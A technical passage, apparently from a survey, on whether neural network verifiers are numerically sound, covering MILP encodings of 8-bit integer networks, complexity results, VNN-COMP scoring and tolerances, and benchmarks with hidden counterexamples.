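In the example neuron, v = 14.9375 and F = 4. With c = 15/16, the inequalities become 14 ≤ z ≤ 14.9375, and 14 is the only integer in that range. The limits on c matter for soundness. If c were 0.9, z would have to lie between 14.0375 and 14.9375, a range that contains no integer. The solver would find no solution, and a verifier that searches for counterexamples would treat this as a proof.

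The MILP encodes saturation and ReLU with 0-or-1 variables, much as a MILP for an ordinary ReLU network does. The next table shows how many problems the MILP method and an earlier bit-vector method each failed to solve. The time limit was 60 seconds for the smallest digit classifier and one or two hours for the others.

| Network | Problems | MILP, 1 thread | MILP, 8 threads | Bit-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
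| Digits, 2 layers of 16 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Digits, 10 layers of 10 | 100 | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256, from VNN-COMP | 15 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Vehicle collisions | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic networks with constant output | 81 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 180 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

The largest of these networks have about 269,000 parameters, five times as many as the classifier that Henzinger and colleagues used. On that classifier and a similar one for pictures of clothing, the MILP method solved all 800 problems, while the improved bit-vector method left 288 unsolved within three minutes. The median times were almost the same, so the MILP method's advantage was on the hard problems. The bit-vector solver did better on the aircraft networks, and Mistry and colleagues could not fully explain why.

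The MILP method also handles wider numbers better. A bit-vector formula grows with every added bit, whereas the MILP keeps the same variables and only changes their limits. But the solver, Gurobi, represents those variables in float64 and accepts values within 10^-9 of an integer. Mistry and colleagues recommend c = 1 − 2^-2B for B-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, c is 1.5 × 10^-5 below 1, far more than the tolerance. With 16-bit numbers, the gap is only 2.3 × 10^-10, so Gurobi can accept a z that is one too small. This would add behaviour that the network doesn't have and could cause a false alarm. Choosing c = 1 − 2^-(F+1) for each shift would leave equal margins on both sides, which are 1/32 in the example.

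False proofs are still possible even though the encoding is exact, because rounding may cause the solver to wrongly dismiss a case, as in any MILP verifier. Exact MILP solving should suit these problems well, since every number in an integer network is rational and has few digits. The description of the network must also match the hardware, or the verifier would prove a property of a different network. The worked example by Mistry and colleagues limits 8-bit results to between −256 and 255, although their general formula gives the correct limits, −128 and 127.

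Dropping the requirement that z be an integer leaves two linear inequalities, which a bound propagation method could use directly. This relaxation would scale better than exact solving, but it would allow each neuron an error of almost one unit of the number format, and these errors would accumulate through the layers much as they do in FMIPVerify and DeepPoly. With 256 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and a unit of 1/16, the errors from one layer could change each value in the next by up to 0.75.

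### Is the integer problem harder?

Verifying ReLU networks in real arithmetic is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property is a bit-vector formula. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. They suggest that this hardness result helps explain why verifiers for quantized networks handled smaller networks than verifiers for real arithmetic.

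The proof starts from statements such as "for every a there is a b such that a formula holds". Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. Each variable becomes the output of one unit, which is a number with 2^k bits, where k is the number of "for every" variables. Each bit gives the variable's value under one of the 2^k possible assignments to the "for every" variables. The network description stays short because it gives the number of bits in binary, which takes only about k digits.

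No deployed network uses numbers of that size, so the theorem has little bearing on 8-bit networks. If the number of bits is fixed at 8, a counterexample is short and running the network checks it quickly, so the problem is in NP, like the real-arithmetic one. Henzinger and colleagues note that their bit-vector properties are more general than the linear inequalities most users need. The later MILP results also suggest that much of the gap came from the solvers.

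### Keeping the original network's classifications

Quantization changes some classifications, so a developer who has tested a floating-point network has to test its integer version again. A bound on how far the two networks' outputs can differ can make retesting unnecessary by identifying inputs on which their classifications must agree. For other inputs, a program can run the floating-point network.

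Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, describe their work as the first to guarantee formally that a quantized network's classifications match the original's. One of their mechanisms guarantees complete agreement and reduces computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. The other reached almost complete agreement in their experiments and reduced computation by a factor of 4.1. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) also aims to preserve the top class, but by finding the minimum precision required.

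If the quantized system always agrees with the floating-point network, a valid robustness certificate for that network also holds for the system. But the certificate has to be valid for the floating-point network as executed. If two summation orders give different classes for some input, the quantized system can agree with only one of them. Agreement can therefore extend a sound floating-point guarantee to cheaper hardware, but that guarantee has to be established separately.

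### Which deployed models qualify

Integer networks were in practical use before verifiers could handle them. Henzinger and colleagues cite Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a driver-assistance computer designed to run 8-bit networks. Mistry and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy at that precision as small, so accuracy is usually not the main obstacle. Networks whose weights take only three values, or two in binarized networks, risk losing more accuracy. An 8-bit score has only 256 possible values, so outputs can tie, and the specification needs a rule for equal scores.

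A network with integer weights may still compute in floating point. Many 4-bit versions of large language models store only the weights as integers and convert them to a 16-bit floating-point format before multiplying, so the results still depend on the order in which the products are added. Other deployments use 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point formats instead of integers.

Some 8-bit models multiply integers and add the products in a 32-bit register, which makes each dot product exact. The software then typically converts the sum to float32 and multiplies it by a floating-point scale factor, which introduces rounding. With 4,096 inputs, the sum can reach 66 million, too large for float32 to represent every integer exactly, so the conversion can also round. The scaled result still has only two or three roundings instead of thousands, and their error doesn't depend on the summation order.

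The remaining floating-point steps can undo this advantage. Transformers usually compute softmax and normalisation in floating point and then round the results to integers for the next layer. If a value lies close to the boundary between two integers, a tiny error can change which one it rounds to. With activations between −1 and 1 and steps of 1/127, an error of 10^-7 can become a change of about 0.008, roughly 80,000 times as large. A worst-case analysis has to allow a full step wherever a value might lie near such a boundary, so mixing integer and floating-point arithmetic can make a deviation bound larger than it would be without quantization.

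An exact proof for a large model would require integer versions of normalisation, softmax and every scale factor, with a specified rounding rule for each. All correct implementations would then agree exactly, which would be a substantial benefit even without a robustness proof. Proving robustness would still require a verifier that can handle billions of parameters, thousands of times as many as the largest networks that Mistry and colleagues verified.

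## Testing whether a verifier is numerically sound

A claim of numerical soundness usually comes from the people who built the verifier. Outsiders can test it by giving the verifier queries whose answers they already know, or by comparing its verdicts with those of other verifiers. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, relies mostly on comparison.

### How the competition scores a verdict

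*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had thirteen verifiers. A correct answer, whether "holds" or "violated", earns 10 points. An incorrect answer loses 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. The organisers then scale the totals so that each benchmark, a set of related queries, counts for at most 100.

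The organisers don't know the right answer to most queries. If two verifiers disagree, the one that answered "violated" has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample fails this check, or nobody supplies one, the "holds" verdict counts as correct. A false proof therefore earns 10 points unless a competitor exposes it. If q is the probability that a "holds" verdict is false and a competitor exposes it, the average score is

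10(1 − q) − 150q = 10 − 160q

and answering "holds" pays whenever q is below 1/16. The penalty is a weak deterrent against false proofs caused by rounding, because the violations they miss are often tiny and hard to find.

SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but in 2025 it still received credit for 1,122 of them under the strict scoring, more than PyRAT's 1,074.

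Comparing verifiers can also fail to reveal any errors. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 Marabou reported 100% of a benchmark of small vision transformers as verified. The benchmark's creators had removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample, and no other verifier found a counterexample to any of the remaining queries. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

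### Which run decides, and with what tolerance

A counterexample near the boundary can violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers first noticed this in 2025, so they scored that year's results twice. Under the strict scoring, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property when they ran it, while the lenient scoring allowed a tolerance of 10^-6.

In 2026 they used a single scoring with two grades of counterexample. For both grades, the input had to lie exactly within the permitted region, and ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 evaluated the network on a CPU. If the outputs violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and refuted any "holds" verdict on the same query. If they violated it only within an absolute tolerance of 10^-4, the verifier still got full points, but the counterexample did not refute "holds" verdicts.

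The ban on input tolerance matters because enlarging the input region changes the problem. For example, the toy network's output never falls below −4, but it could reach −4.000002 if each input could exceed its limit by 10^-6.

The reference run itself rounds, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it need not match the real-number network that many verifiers assume. Each team also chooses the type of machine used for its run, and Schlögl and colleagues found that results can differ between CPUs.

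### How a tolerance hides a rounding error

Suppose a network computes two scores in float32. The score of class j is exactly 300 + 2^-15. The score of class c is the sum of 300 and seven terms of 2^-17. Float32 numbers near 300 are 2^-15 apart, so the margin of c over j depends on the order of addition:

| How the network adds the terms of c | Score of c | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| In exact arithmetic | 300 + 7 × 2^-17 | +2.3 × 10^-5 |
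| One at a time, starting from 300 | 300 | −3.1 × 10^-5 |
| The seven small terms first | 300 + 2^-14 | +3.1 × 10^-5 |

Verifier A proves that the margin is positive, which is true of the exact network but false on a device that starts from 300. Verifier B runs the network in the second row's order and reports a counterexample. If the reference run adds the small terms first, it gives +3.1 × 10^-5, which is within the 2026 tolerance. Both verifiers then receive 10 points for contradictory answers, and the count of incorrect results does not reflect the rounding error.

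If the reference run starts from 300 instead, A loses 150 points despite being right about the exact network.

The lenient scoring of 2025 could penalise A for a correct result. Dividing every number in the example by 64 changes only the exponents, and the reference margin becomes +4.8 × 10^-7. With a tolerance of 10^-6, the scoring accepts B's counterexample and counts A's proof as wrong, although the property holds in exact arithmetic and in the reference run.

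An absolute tolerance also doesn't scale with the scores. Between 4,096 and 8,192, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 4.9 × 10^-4 apart, so a tolerance of 10^-4 is smaller than one rounding step.

### How many answers were wrong

The next table combines the regular-track counts for 2026 with those in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The counts include "holds" verdicts that a counterexample contradicted and "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample.

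| Verifier | 2025, strict | 2025, lenient | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

The 2026 total is weak evidence about false proofs because most of it comes from Agate, whose developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

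In the two columns for 2025, the tolerance of 10^-6 added 433 incorrect answers and the number of credited "holds" verdicts fell by 433, so every added error was a "holds" verdict. These verdicts depend on differences of a millionth or less in the reference outputs. Some may be false proofs that the strict scoring missed, and others correct proofs that the tolerance wrongly overturned, as in the example above. Evaluating the submitted counterexamples in exact arithmetic would expose some of the false proofs.

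PyRAT had no errors in 2026, but this hardly tests its claim to floating-point soundness. The claim covers only CPUs, and PyRAT's developers entered it on a GPU machine, where it can use either the CPU or the GPU.

Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 1,947 "holds" verdicts and no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This record is good evidence against frequent, large errors, but the competition would rarely detect errors the size of a rounding step.

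### Queries with hidden counterexamples

A benchmark with known answers can test a verifier without relying on competing verifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, each taking 10 to 75 input values, to misclassify specific inputs that standard attacks fail to find. This gave them 206 queries for which a verifier that answers "holds" is certainly wrong. They added 260 ordinary queries so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

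| Verifier | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 10 or 7, depending on how it splits cases | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 or 4, depending on how it splits cases | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh networks and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The errors in αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and the library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected that its errors came from its connection to Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems, but nobody established the cause. Marabou's 2024 version gave no false proofs, partly because it did not support the vision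 transformers and proved none of the tanh queries, true or false.

The benchmark found at least one serious programming bug but no confirmed rounding error. It isn't sensitive enough to find most rounding errors, because training aimed to give the wrong class a lead of 0.01 at each hidden counterexample, which is probably thousands of times the typical float32 error in networks this small.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the benchmark's sensitivity by planting bugs in αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT. On four convolutional models, they shrank the input region and all intermediate bounds by a chosen fraction. Neither verifier produced a false proof until that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the model and verifier. Rounding in the wrong direction usually shifts a float32 bound by about one part in ten million, which is far smaller than the errors this test exposed.

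The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, and it leaves less room for error. Each network encodes a random logical formula, and half of the 100 formulas have a solution. A counterexample must keep the second output at or below zero, which only inputs made up entirely of zeros and ones can do. A verifier can discard a real counterexample if its lower bound on that output is even slightly too high. The network's own arithmetic probably causes little trouble, though, because adding small whole numbers involves no rounding.

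### How the methods compare in scale

Verifiers that assume real arithmetic have been tried on much larger networks than verifiers that account for how the network runs. The table lists the largest networks for each method, with an integer method for comparison.

| Method | Network | Property | Arithmetic covered | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 138 million parameters (VGG-16) | Same class when one or more of 150,528 input values change | Real numbers | A10G GPU |
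| GPUPoly | About 1 million neurons, 34 layers | Robustness, limit per pixel | Format and order of its own analysis | GPU |
| Murray's Lipschitz certifier | 4.2 million parameters | Robustness, Euclidean distance | Float32, any order | Laptop CPU |
| FMIPVerify | Roughly 20,000 parameters | Robustness, 7 × 7-pixel images | Floating point | MILP solver |
| ESBMC | About 300 parameters | Checks in C code | Float32, order fixed by the code | CPU |
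| Mistry and colleagues' MILP method | 269,000 parameters | Properties of digit classifiers | 8-bit integers, any order | CPU |

The first row shows that αβ-CROWN solved some queries on VGG-16, not that it proved robustness in general. It scored 2,344 points across 24 benchmarks worth at most 100 each, so it earned at least 44 on the VGG-16 benchmark. Some of that benchmark's 18 queries allow only a single pixel to change, and some of the answers may have been counterexamples rather than proofs.

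Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of how hard a network is to verify. Murray's largest network has only 28 inputs and was trained for Lipschitz certification. The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark uses models with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and its creators replaced layer normalisation with the simpler batch normalisation. Transformers are therefore hard to verify even without accounting for rounding.

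### What a numerical test suite would contain

Each test should state which network the verdict is about. A suite can store known bad inputs together with their margins in exact arithmetic and in several executions. What a "holds" verdict refutes then depends on both signs:

| Exact margin | Executed margin | What a "holds" verdict refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Theoretical soundness, and practical soundness for that execution |
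| Negative | Positive | Theoretical soundness only |
| Positive | Negative | Practical soundness for that execution only |

The exact margin is easy to compute for a ReLU network. Float32 weights and inputs are integers divided by powers of two, so a program can add and multiply them without rounding. Each layer adds at least 24 bits to the length of the numbers, which is manageable for one input at a time. For tanh or sigmoid networks, high-precision interval arithmetic can usually determine the sign of the margin.

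The executions should cover float16, bfloat16, float32 and float64, and several summation orders, batch sizes, convolution algorithms and software libraries. The test networks of Szász and colleagues, Murray's counterexamples and NeuroCodeBench 2.0 already supply parts of this. The suite should also include overflow, subnormal numbers and tied scores.

The size of the violations should vary, for instance from 10^-2 down to a single rounding step, so that the results show how small an error the suite can detect. Developers of the suite could check this by planting numerical faults in a verifier, such as rounding one layer's bounds to nearest instead of outward, or analysing a float32 network as if it ran in float64. If the suite misses these faults, passing it is weak evidence that a verifier is numerically sound.

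Checking only final verdicts can miss an error in one layer because slack in later layers can hide it. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, also compares sampled runs with the bounds it computed to detect unsoundness in verifiers. If such a check covers every unit, it can catch errors that later slack would hide. In the earlier three-digit example, it would find that the unit's computed value lies below its exact lower bound, even if the final verdict were correct.

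A suite must also measure how much a verifier proves. The best measure is the share of certificates on ordinary networks that the verifier keeps once it accounts for rounding, as in the earlier comparison of Murray's certifier with GPUPoly. The suite should also switch off preliminary counterexample searches, as Tsao and Talbot did.

### Why passing tests is not proof

A sound verifier never gives a false proof, so one false proof refutes soundness, but correct answers on some queries do not establish it for the rest. PyRAT gave no false proofs on the 186 hidden counterexamples in models it supports. These are not a random sample of all queries with a counterexample. If they were, we could be 95% confident that PyRAT gives a false proof on fewer than 1.6% of such queries. A supplier who chooses the weights can also look for queries that get false proofs, as Murray's altered models showed.

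A verifier can also pass a test by luck, as CROWN did on Jia and Rinard's edge inputs, and a later version with tighter bounds might fail. The verifier therefore needs retesting with each new version, and whenever a library or processor it relies on changes.

Tests are useful even when a method has a soundness theorem, because the theorem depends on assumptions about the code and the hardware. Tests can reveal, for example, that the code omits an error term or that an accelerator truncates results instead of rounding to nearest.
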